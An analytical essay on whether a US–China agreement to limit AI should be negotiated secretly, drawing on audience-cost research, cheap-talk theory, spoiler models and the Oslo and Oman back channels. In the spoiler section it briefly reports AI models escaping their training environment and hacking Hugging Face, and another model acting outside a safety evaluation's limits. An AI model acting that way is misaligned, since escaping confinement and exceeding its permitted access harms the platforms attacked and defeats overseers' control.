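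Arden's leader does better by demanding 6, whatever Brell does. He gets 5.5 instead of 5 if Brell is silent, and 4.5 instead of 4.33 if Brell demands 6. The same is true of Brell's leader, so both make the demand and get 4.5, although each would get 5 if both stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Leventoğlu and Tarar see it as a rationale for secret negotiations, since a leader who has not announced any talks has no occasion to announce a demand.

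A larger penalty at home can make a deal impossible. If leaders lost more than 3 points at home for each missing point, no division of the 10 would leave both with at least the 2 they get from failure. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, found a similar danger in a model of military crises. War can result when both sides use public commitments as leverage, even if each knows exactly how determined the other is.

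The example assumes that the two sides are equally strong, know each other's payoffs and follow Nash's formula. It also fixes the demand at 6 and treats the political penalty as a loss that benefits nobody. Its most important assumption is that a leader faces a penalty for a disappointing deal but no extra penalty if the talks fail.

The result would change if voters also punished a failure to reach a deal. A leader who demanded 6 and got only the 2 points that come with no deal would lose those 2 at home for falling 4 short, leaving him with 0. That would weaken his threat to walk out. Even if only Arden's leader had made a demand, Nash's formula would split the 10 points evenly, and after the penalty at home he would end up with 4.5 and Brell's leader with 5. Neither leader would want to make a public demand, so there would be no dilemma. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on whether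 voters dislike a weak deal more than no deal.

### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz surveyed American adults, giving them short stories in which a country sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some people read that the president kept the United States out of the conflict. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back with American troops and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the only difference was the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the threat. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions.

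Tomz's experiment supports Fearon's basic idea better than his account of escalation. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found the political damage from backing down was greater if fighting had begun, but not if the president had only made a show of force. In Fearon's model, leaders increase that damage step by step before any fighting starts.

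Some of the people who disapproved may also have disliked the threat more than the retreat. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) added a group who read that the president made the threat and carried it out. Comparing the three groups let them separate disapproval of inconsistency from disapproval of threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. They found both, and concluded that the earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about consistency. Doves were more likely to object to the threat, and hawks to the retreat. A leader who takes a hard line on AI and then softens it may therefore please the voters who never liked the hard line.

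An international agreement on AI would be more like a trade agreement than a threat to use troops. Chaudoin (2012) tested how Americans react when their leader breaks a trade agreement. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little. Only those without an opinion on trade cared that the leader had been inconsistent.

Leaders can also reduce the public disapproval they face for backing down or compromising. In *Is there a Trump effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this for Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished him about equally for backing down from a threat. But the punishment was milder if he explained that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this explanation. In *The Power of Compromise* (2020), Brutger likewise challenges the assumption that leaders who compromise must lose approval.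 His experiments examined how they can avoid the loss, for instance by proposing the compromise themselves.

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found much less evidence of them than the surveys would suggest. Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which such costs shaped the outcome. They found no case in which a public that favoured restraint punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where they did find audience costs, the public already wanted a hard line and had often pushed the leader into making the threat. That makes it hard to tell whether voters were angry about the inconsistency or about the soft policy.

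Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make the clear commitments that the theory requires. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without saying which, and can later claim that the rival's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott of the Olympics had already fulfilled the threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after reviewing about a dozen great-power crises. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, for example, the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, had made no precise commitment that anyone could blame him for breaking, according to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes on Trachtenberg's article.

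These histories cannot settle whether leaders suffer for making empty threats. If leaders fear the consequences, they will avoid making such threats, and historians will seldom see anyone suffer for one. But the histories do weaken the case for secrecy in one respect, because a leader who speaks vaguely in public can keep much of the freedom that a private channel would give him.

### Do Chinese leaders face such costs?

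Jessica Chen Weiss (2014), in *Powerful Patriots*, argued that Chinese leaders can make public threats believable by allowing nationalist protests. On a simple reading of Fearon, Xi Jinping should find it hard to make such threats believable and easy to back down, because he does not face a competitive election. But nationalist protests are dangerous for the government, since a crowd that starts by denouncing a foreign country may turn on its own rulers. Allowing them shows that the government would find a concession politically risky. The government can stop them when it wants to stay free to compromise. It allowed demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the two governments settled that crisis in less than two weeks.

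Snyder and Borghard object that this uses the term too broadly, because a government that disappoints angry nationalists may suffer politically even if it never made a threat. The distinction may matter little to a negotiator, since the concession becomes politically damaging either way.

Later surveys tested the narrower claim in China. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese citizens about territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did in Tomz's experiment. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They were also more forgiving if the government justified restraint by promising future success. *Can China Back Down?* (Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, 2017) similarly found that Chinese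 leaders could make a retreat more acceptable by citing a suitable reason, such as United Nations mediation.

So Chinese leaders probably face audience costs, but they can control them more than an American president can. They can censor the news, discourage protest and avoid explicit promises. Xi's public statements on AI, such as his call for human control, have been broad enough to fit many agreements. His more important audience may be the senior officials and military officers who could resist a limit or weaken his position. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that such elites can hold some authoritarian leaders to account, and surveys of ordinary citizens do not measure what these elites would tolerate.

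### What American voters think about limits on AI

Most American voters seem to want more caution about AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 favoured careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast and stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). By May, 77% considered federal regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In March, a slight majority of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found majority support for safety measures over either a ban or a free hand for companies, though the institute has links to advocacy on the issue.

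Competition with China weakens this support less than politicians often assume. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the same company had found that most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down, so voters want both, but most choose safety when they have to pick.

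In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% considered it of little or no importance. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%) called it extremely or very important, so a Republican president would have to persuade more of his own supporters to accept a ceiling. Only 12% of Americans thought the country was ahead of China, and 36% thought it was behind. If a president agreed to a ceiling in order to preserve an American lead, many voters would not believe the lead existed.

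There seems to be no published poll on a US–China deal to limit AI. The closest survey is YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), which covered 1,068 adult citizens in May. It found that 53% opposed letting American companies share AI research with Chinese companies, and only 10% were in favour. Support for sharing medical research was higher, at 39%. Yet 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and only 15% a more distant one. Opponents of a limit on both countries could easily describe an exchange of test results as sharing research, even though the limit would not require companies to share theirs.

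The answers about domestic rules are also an imperfect guide to opinion on a treaty. Change Research asked people to imagine that the United States might fall behind because of its own rules. A treaty that held China to the same limit should be more popular, because it would remove some of that worry. But voters would have to believe that China was complying, and 54% of YouGov's respondents regarded China as unfriendly or an enemy. More than a third had no opinion on sharing AI research. If Chaudoin's result for trade holds for AI, news that a president had broken his word would affect such people most.

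On this evidence, an American president might lose fairly little support among voters for accepting a limit on AI. Technology companies, their investors and security officials have more to lose from a limit and follow its terms more closely, so they may punish a concession more than the general public would. National polls do not capture their views. Secrecy would then help mainly by keeping these groups from mobilising before a deal was ready, and less by hiding a compromise from voters.

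Voters who want more caution might also blame a president for letting AI talks collapse. In the bargaining example, the prisoner's dilemma disappeared once leaders faced a penalty for failed talks as well as for a weak deal. If voters would punish both, neither side would gain much leverage from public demands, and open negotiation would be less risky than the theory of military crises implies. A pollster could test this by asking people how they would judge a president who rejected a limit that China had accepted.

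Trump has already declared publicly that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", as Pew Research Center notes. His statement has the kind of loophole that Snyder and Borghard describe, even though it sounds like a demand for the larger share. He could accept a ceiling on both countries and still say that American systems were the most powerful under it. He would find a ceiling much harder to explain if he had promised never to accept one.

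## Can a promise made in private be believed?

Voters may punish a leader who breaks a public promise (an "audience cost"), but they cannot punish him for breaking a promise they never heard. Suppose Arden's president privately tells Brell that Arden has paused its largest training run. He has much the same reason to say this whether or not it is true, because Brell might respond by pausing too. Brell learns nothing from a message it would have received either way. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk", and many scholars of international relations have doubted that they can influence a rival.

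Rivals have reason to be suspicious. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, a review of research, Trager (2016) cites the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a threat should come just before the blow, so that the threatened ruler had no time to find allies. A ruler who followed this advice would sound peaceful until the last moment. Yet governments do learn from diplomatic conversation. Trager found that about half of the inferences British foreign-policy officials recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters.

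A message that anyone could easily send can still be informative if a liar would suffer from being believed. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of a job applicant who claims many hours of flying experience. An employer hiring a pilot can give the claim some weight, because an inexperienced applicant who got the job might crash the plane. Theories of private diplomacy differ over what similar consequence would deter a state from lying.

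### A reputation for honesty

Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that getting caught in a lie makes a state harder to believe later. In her model, states meet repeatedly in different disputes, and a state that its rivals have caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. Honesty therefore usually serves a state better than lying. States still bluff when an issue matters enough to risk their reputation but not enough to fight over.

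Concern for its reputation will keep a state from lying only if its rival is likely enough to discover the lie. Suppose Arden gains 5 points by secretly continuing the training run, whether or not Brell discovers it, and that being believed in future talks is worth 20. If Brell has a 10% chance of discovering the run, Arden's expected loss is only 2 points, so it gains by lying. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. A state that bluffs in a military crisis often reveals the bluff by backing down when its rival stands firm, but a state hiding a training run may never face such a test.

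Scholars also disagree about how much reputation matters. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Trager reads the diplomatic record differently and thinks a reputation for keeping commitments has been an important force. Sartori's model has a second solution, in which nobody listens to diplomatic messages, so nobody has a reason to make them accurate. Two governments that already distrust each other could get stuck in that situation.

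### Threats that could backfire

Reputation does not seem to explain every case in which a rival believed a private message. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply was too vague to put much of Germany's reputation at stake, and no domestic audience heard it. The Russians still took it seriously, and according to one of their diplomats, it led them to give up the idea of declaring war on Austria.

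Trager explains this by the risk Germany took. Even a hint of a threat might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria, so the Russians could infer that it cared a good deal.

In a hypothetical example, Arden privately threatens Brell over an island. Brell is equally likely to give way or to form a hostile alliance that leaves Arden 4 points worse off. If the island is worth *v* points to Arden, Arden gains an average of ½*v* − 2 points by making the threat. This is positive only if *v* is more than 4, so Brell learns from the threat that the island is worth more than 4 points to Arden.

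This stops working if Brell's reaction is too predictable. If Brell were almost sure to give way, Arden would make the threat even over a trivial issue, and Brell would learn nothing from it. If Brell were almost sure to prepare for war, a determined Arden might do better to hide its intentions and attack without warning. In Trager's model, war can therefore happen because a determined state kept quiet, even though its rival would have given way if it had known how determined that state was.

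Trager's mechanism helps make threats believable, but it makes most promises of restraint harder to believe. Germany's message was believable because it invited a hostile response. Arden would encourage Brell to relax by assuring it that training has paused, which is what Arden would want if it were cheating. By the same logic, a private admission of bad news should be easier to believe. If Arden told Brell that it had resumed training, Brell would have little reason to suspect a lie, unless Arden wanted to frighten Brell into a concession.

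### The secret as leverage

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that a leader with strong opponents at home takes a risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy can reveal the contact and leave the leader to be punished at home. She calls this an "autonomous risk" because the leader can no longer control it once the talks begin. The enemy can infer that a leader who accepts this risk probably means what he says. She tests the theory on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and on the secret Israel-PLO talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accord.

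Both cases ended in a breakthrough, so they cannot show how often a leader gave a rival this kind of leverage and the rival still did not believe him. The leverage is also a clumsy way to enforce a promise. Brell could expose Arden just as easily if Arden had kept its word, and could threaten to do so to extract something else. Exposure might also hurt Brell's own leader or end a channel that Brell wanted to keep. Leaders may not want to give a rival such power. Reiter (2025) disputes the common view that states must tie their hands to be credible, and argues that they prefer flexible policies.

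The official dialogue between the United States and China offers little of this leverage because both governments have acknowledged it, so revealing that Scott Bessent talks to He Lifeng about AI would no longer embarrass him. But because Trump has publicly demanded the most powerful AI systems, Beijing could do him some damage, at least among AI companies and security officials, by revealing a secret promise to pause American training. Xi would probably risk less by making the same promise because he has more control over the reaction at home.

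### The Berlin documents

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested how much private words influenced a government in a real crisis. They chose the dispute over Berlin from 1958 to 1963, which began when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave their part of the city. They collected more than 18,000 documents:

- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats in Germany and Moscow, recorded what Soviet officials said in private.
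- 10,715 translations of broadcasts and press releases, which a CIA service had made at the time, recorded what the Soviet side said in public.
- 3,726 internal White House documents showed what American leaders made of Soviet intentions.

The researchers divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified 1,909 of them by hand. They judged whether each Soviet passage expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, including vague threats and threats to cut off Western access to the city. For each White House passage, they judged whether the writer perceived such a willingness. They then trained a statistical model on the words in these passages and used it to classify the other 35,000 or so. They also compiled a separate list of 91 hostile actions from *New York Times* articles, mostly stopping military convoys but also testing missiles and nuclear weapons and building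 the Berlin Wall.

They measured White House belief by counting the documents each week that expressed a perception of Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5. The table shows how much one additional threat or hostile action eventually raised that number, as a percentage of the average. Each range covers estimates with and without controls for American elections, other US–Soviet disputes and the change of president in 1961. The figures come from an April 2018 draft. The published estimates differ somewhat, but the order of the signals is the same.

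| Soviet signal | Counting all statements | Counting only senior officials' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +11.9% to +16.5% | +11.6% to +14.9% |
| Private threat | +1.6% to +2.6% | +5.4% to +8.4% |
| Public threat | −1.1% to −0.6% | +1.8% to +2.8% |

Actions had the largest effect, and private threats had more effect than public ones. This contradicts the simple version of audience-cost theory, which predicts that public threats are the most convincing. But threats of either kind had a small effect. With the controls included, seven or eight private threats from senior officials produced one more White House document. The effect of public threats was too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. For senior officials, the margins of error of all three estimates also overlap, so the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table.

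Katagiri and Min attribute the advantage of private messages to the noise in public ones. A public speech addresses voters, allies and enemies at once, so a foreign government struggles to tell which parts are meant for it. Their example is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

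Private Soviet messages may have seemed clearer partly because American diplomats chose which remarks were worth reporting to Washington, while the translation service recorded Soviet public statements in bulk. Counting only senior officials reduces this problem but does not remove it. The method also assumes that when Soviet threats and White House concern rose together, the threats caused the concern.

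The study covers one crisis and only what the White House believed, so it cannot show whether Khrushchev believed what Kennedy told him in private. The White House may also have been wrong. Khrushchev withdrew his first ultimatum within about six months, so some of the threats that worried American officials may have been bluffs.

### Believing a promise of restraint

The Berlin study looked for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force, but it did not measure whether a private promise to hold back reassured the White House. Most research on private signalling has the same gap, even though an agreement to limit AI depends on such promises.

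A state makes a false threat to seem more dangerous than it is, and a false promise of restraint to seem less dangerous. If Brell believes Arden's false threat, it gives up something it could have kept, but if it believes a false promise to pause, it may slow its own work while Arden pulls ahead. A promise of restraint also has to keep holding after it is made, because Arden could truthfully say on Monday that it has paused a training run and then restart it on Friday.

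*Costly Concealment* (2022) uses a formal model to show that a state can reassure its rivals simply by behaving cooperatively, because a hostile state would find it costly to do the same while secretly planning something else. The argument could apply to AI if hiding a large training run meant misleading hundreds of employees, the electricity company and the chip suppliers. It would be weaker if the state could disguise the run as ordinary work in an already busy data centre.

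### Telling a rival that training has paused

Arden could support its private message with actions Brell can observe. It might rent the chips from the paused run to outside customers, or postpone a model it had already announced. These steps would cost Arden money if it meant to continue the run, though it might have other chips to use. The Berlin results suggest that Brell would give these steps more weight than words, but those results concern hostile actions. A pause is also harder to see than a convoy stopped at a checkpoint, though technical checks could help.

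A trusted envoy would also help. Trager notes that diplomats have often attributed reputations to individuals as well as states. The envoy's rank may matter too. *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations* (Kaya Uyar, 2025) compared secret talks between democratic governments and rebel groups, and found that rebel violence fell significantly when senior representatives led the talks but not when junior ones did. But governments may send senior people when a deal is already close, which would produce the same pattern. An envoy also has to know the truth. Companies, not the government, carry out most frontier training in the United States, so a Treasury secretary could honestly report a pause that a company had not carried out, and Brell would have reason to ask how the envoy knew.

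A record of kept promises would make the message more believable, especially if Brell had been able to check that they were kept. The United States and China have little such record on AI. They agreed to a second session after Geneva and never held it. They could start with small commitments, such as sending an agreed set of test results by a certain date. But a government that planned to cheat could keep several small promises to gain trust before breaking a large one, so keeping the small ones is only moderate evidence that it will keep the large one.

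Arden's president could also put the assurance in a signed letter, which Brell could publish if it discovered that the run had continued. The letter would give him something to lose if he had opponents who would use it against him. But the threat of publication would not deter him if Brell had no way to find out about the run.

Private messages and visible actions work best together, because a message can explain an action that would otherwise be ambiguous. If Brell saw electricity use at one of Arden's data centres fall by half, it would not know whether Arden had paused a training run, moved it or shut down for repairs. A senior envoy from Arden could name the site beforehand, say when the power would drop and for how long, and invite Brell to watch. Brell would then have a specific prediction to check, and Arden would have to arrange the drop at the promised time even if it was lying about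 the reason.

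## Does secrecy keep opponents from wrecking a deal?

Opponents of an agreement, whom writers on peace processes call spoilers, can wreck it even when the two governments believe each other. Back-channel negotiators hope to finish a deal before spoilers can organise against it, and they sometimes do. They have had much less success protecting a deal after it becomes public.

### What spoilers want

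Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, sorted spoilers of peace in civil wars by their aims. Limited spoilers have a particular grievance, such as a demand for recognition or a share in government. Total spoilers insist on holding all the power. Greedy spoilers fall in between, and their demands grow or shrink with the losses and risks of fighting on. Mediators can offer inducements to a limited spoiler and can accommodate a greedy one if its losses from war would be heavy enough, but no agreement will satisfy a total spoiler. Stedman warned that mediators often misjudge which type they face, for instance because they have already committed to working with the group.

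Stedman's distinction is still useful here, although he was writing about armed groups and opponents of an AI agreement would mostly lobby, sue and leak. A chip maker that wants compensation for lost sales is a limited opponent, and a government that hides the talks from the company may lose support it could have bought fairly cheaply. A politician who rejects any deal with China will attack the agreement whenever it becomes public, so hiding the talks from him at least gains time.

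Opponents of a deal are rarely strong enough to stop two leaders from signing it. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, used a game-theoretic model to explain how extremists can succeed anyway. After an attack, the targeted side considers whether the moderates it is negotiating with could have prevented it. If they seem strong enough to have done so, the attack looks like evidence of bad faith. The peace process is more likely to survive when the moderates seem weak, because the attack then shows little about their intentions.

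For example, suppose that Arden and Brell have agreed to limit training runs, and Arden thinks it 70% likely that Brell's government is honest. A company in Brell then starts a forbidden run. Arden regards Brell's government as strong, so it assumes that an honest government would let this happen 10% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. Its confidence in Brell's honesty should fall to

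(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%.

If Arden thought Brell's government was weak, it might expect an honest government to fail 50% of the time. The same calculation would then give 66%, and the agreement would probably survive.

This could be a particular problem for China, because foreign officials who assume that Beijing controls its AI companies would probably treat a breach by one of them as government policy. The breach might also be accidental. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3 later acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. If an agreement had been in force, accidents like these could have damaged trust as much as sabotage. Negotiating in secret would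 not prevent this, because the damage comes after the deal is made.

### Why back channels become a habit

Wanis-St. John argues that leaders use back channels to manage four kinds of uncertainty. They do not know what they will have to concede just to start talking, since meeting an enemy in public can amount to recognising it. They do not know what spoilers will do, what the other side really wants, or whether the talks will succeed. In a back channel, they can drop their preconditions without admitting it, try out ideas that would be unacceptable in public, and abandon failed talks without anyone hearing about them. Back-channel negotiators also tend to be close to the leader, so they have more freedom to depart from declared policy.

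These advantages shrink with repeated use. People left out of the first deal come to expect another and organise against it in advance. The leader then faces what Wanis-St. John calls an implementation dilemma, because carrying out the agreement angers the groups at home that had no part in it, while failing to carry it out destroys the other side's trust. Many leaders respond by opening another back channel, which leaves the public even less prepared. Running two channels also encourages "channel shopping". Saeb Erekat, who negotiated for the Palestinians in both kinds of talks, complained that when the Israelis disliked what he told them officially, they secretly went to his colleague for a better offer.

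Wanis-St. John therefore recommends using secrecy early and then reducing it as leaders build public support. He drew his propositions mostly from the Israeli–Palestinian talks and asked other researchers to test them elsewhere.

### Oslo

The public peace talks that began in 1991 excluded the PLO at Israel's insistence. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza had to attend as part of Jordan's delegation, and two years of negotiation, mostly in Washington, produced no agreement. A secret channel opened in Norway in January 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) counted 18 meetings over eight months. Israel's cabinet approved the result on 30 August, with 16 ministers in favour and two abstaining, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Publishes the Oslo Meeting Minutes*. Israel and the PLO signed the Declaration of Principles in Washington on 13 September.

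Secrecy allowed Israel and the PLO to recognise each other. Publicly inviting the PLO to the Washington talks would have been a large concession, and Israel would have had to make it before knowing what it would get in return. In the secret talks in Norway, the two sides could settle the terms of recognition first. Some Israeli negotiators in Washington still thought privately that inviting the PLO there would have produced a better deal. Secrecy also worked against Hamas, the main armed Palestinian opponent of the deal. The agreement caught Hamas by surprise, and its first bombing campaign did not begin until three weeks after the signing.

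The negotiators deferred the hardest questions to later talks: Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, borders and the status of a Palestinian state. Even the parts they agreed on were vague. Israel promised in the declaration to withdraw from the Jericho area, which the Israelis took to mean the city (about 25 square kilometres) and the Palestinians took to mean the whole district (about 300). Israel State Archives' *From declaration to reality* notes that this kind of ambiguity made it possible to sign.

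Political opposition began as soon as the public heard the news. Rabin had no legal duty to ask Israel's parliament, the Knesset, for approval, but he did, and it voted 61 to 50 in favour, with eleven abstentions. In the PLO, the head of the political department, Farouk Kaddoumi, regarded the deal as surrender.

Rabin had also kept his own security chiefs out of the talks. Neriah, Rabin's former political adviser, writes in *Yitzhak Rabin, the Oslo Accords, and the Intelligence Services* that even after the intelligence chiefs discovered the channel, Rabin did not tell them its contents or ask for their views. Makovsky reports in *Making Peace with the PLO* that the army's chief of staff, Ehud Barak, did see the Oslo documents, but this did not give the army a say. When officers joined the next round of talks, on Gaza and Jericho, they took a harder line, and the Palestinian negotiator Hassan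 Asfour blamed this on their exclusion from the Oslo talks.

According to Ben-Dror and Flamer's *Missing the Spoiler*, the small group in Norway also failed to discuss the threat from Hamas in detail, because the Israelis assumed that the PLO would deal with it. This was a serious omission. Intelligence officers might have questioned the assumption if Rabin had consulted them, though they might also have shared it.

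The two sides went back to secret talks almost at once. They opened a channel in Paris in November 1993 and another in January 1995, where negotiators worked out most of the Interim Agreement of September 1995. Uri Savir, Israel's chief negotiator in these talks, later said that relying on them had produced "a detachment from public opinion". The Interim Agreement included an annex on programmes to bring ordinary Israelis and Palestinians together, but by then the opposition had been growing for two years. Five weeks after the signing, an Israeli opponent of the peace process murdered Rabin. Another secret group had just finished a draft on the deferred questions, including Jerusalem and refugees. After the murder, neither side thought it could publish the draft.

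Hamas's next major bombing campaign, in early 1996, fits Kydd and Walter's model. Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, had just won the first Palestinian presidential election with about 88% of the vote. Many Israelis thought he was now strong enough to stop the bombers, so they took the attacks as a sign that he did not want to. Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply. In May, Benjamin Netanyahu, who opposed the process, won the election for prime minister by about one percentage point. His government suspended and renegotiated withdrawals that Israel had already promised.

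Secrecy was not the only cause of this. Hamas and the Israeli far right opposed the substance of the deal and would have fought a publicly negotiated one too, perhaps earlier and more effectively. In February 1994, an Israeli settler massacred Palestinian worshippers in Hebron. The step-by-step timetable also gave opponents on both sides years to act. *Negotiating peace in the shadows* describes back channels as also crucial to the agreements in Northern Ireland and South Africa, which lasted much longer. A possible reason, according to Pruitt, is that heavy reliance on secret talks can produce narrow and flimsy agreements unless leaders spend enough time building a broad coalition of the political centre. In Northern Ireland, several parties joined the final talks, and voters approved the result in a referendum.

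### The Oman channel

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Muscat, Oman, in 2011. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had authorised direct talks, but the Americans had low expectations and the early meetings achieved little. From March 2013, senior officials William Burns and Jake Sullivan led the American side. They met the Iranians at least five times that year, according to MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). The last four meetings took place after Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president in August and produced much of the interim nuclear agreement that Iran and six world powers signed in Geneva on 24 November.

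Burns (2020), in *The Death of a Temperate Leader in an Intemperate Region*, calls the secret US-Iran talks the first sustained diplomatic contact between the two countries in 35 years. The talks probably could not have begun in public, because being seen talking to the other side was so politically damaging in both capitals. But secrecy alone did not produce the agreement, since the channel had been secret for two years without much progress. Rouhani's election seems to have made the difference. He did not know about the channel until he took office, according to Al-Monitor's *Inside the secret US-Iran diplomacy that sealed nuke deal* (2015).

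The Obama administration hid its channel to Iran from Israel and from its own negotiating partners until about two months before the Geneva agreement. But Axios' *Netanyahu rejected an Omani proposal for Israel-Iran talks in 2013* (2020) reports, citing four former Israeli officials, that Netanyahu turned down an Omani offer of a channel between Israel and Iran in mid-2013 because he thought it would legitimise the secret American one. If their account is right, the deal's most determined foreign opponent knew about the American talks before Obama told him in September, even though the United States' negotiating partners did not.

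France balked at a proposed text in early November, and The National's *US and Iran held secret talks on nuclear deal for a year* suggests that the secrecy may explain some of the tension. But France also wanted stricter terms on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and it accepted a revised text two weeks later. Stedman would probably have called France a limited spoiler, if a spoiler at all, because changing the terms was enough to satisfy it.

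After Geneva, the countries negotiated for another 20 months through an acknowledged channel and published the full agreement in July 2015. This is close to the sequence Wanis-St. John recommends. Opponents in the United States had plenty of time to respond. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal. Obama avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs and relied on 42 Democratic senators, who blocked a resolution against the deal. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

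Secrecy made the first serious conversation possible and allowed the two sides to outline an interim agreement. It postponed the conflict with Israel, France and Congress. Negotiators could meet France's objection by changing the text, but Obama never won over the Republican Party, and more openness in 2013 would probably not have helped. The US withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against secret talks, and stronger evidence that a deal one major party rejects may not outlast a change of government, even if the governments finish it openly.

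The two countries were back in Oman in February 2026, eight months after Israel's 12-day war on Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying they would have to deal with the accumulated mistrust before moving to the next level of negotiations.

### Who could wreck a limit on AI

The people Rabin left out included both his enemies and the army that had to carry out the withdrawals. Like the army, most of the likely opponents of an AI limit would have to help carry it out. A government could hide the negotiations from chip makers, AI companies and legislators, but it would need the companies' cooperation to count chips or inspect training runs, and it would need the legislators to pay for inspectors.

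Some of these groups already oppose each other. In July 2025, 20 former officials and security experts urged the Trump administration to reverse its decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. A few weeks later, Nvidia publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before exporting to China, and Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation. The dispute has continued, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to improved relations after the Shenzhen summit. A deal that relaxed chip export controls in return for a ceiling on training could unite the two camps against it, since security advocates would dislike the exports and Nvidia might dislike the ceiling.

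Congress can also complicate dealings with China without voting on an agreement. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage, which Beijing denies. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Huang had agreed to a closed-door interview with three House committees. American officials said Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi. Any private understanding on chips would have been hard to keep from legislators who were already asking questions.

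AI companies are divided over limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for slower or better-paced development at the frontier. But in August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The companies that favour limits may also try to shape them to their advantage. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI propose.

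Developers who publish their model weights have the opposite worry. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His example was that when his staff tried to defend the company against OpenAI's runaway models, the safeguards on closed American models blocked them, so they used an open model from China. Negotiators who heard only from the closed laboratories might never learn that a safety rule could stop a victim from defending itself.

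Security agencies could object to the monitoring. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "backdoors", and cited American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Inspectors who relied on similar hardware to enforce a limit would face the same suspicion.

Allies can disrupt a deal without meaning to. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, and China responded by blocking exports that European car makers needed. Trump and Xi addressed the dispute in the trade deal they reached a few weeks later. A limit on AI chips would depend even more on other countries, because the most advanced chips require Dutch machines and come mostly from Taiwanese factories.

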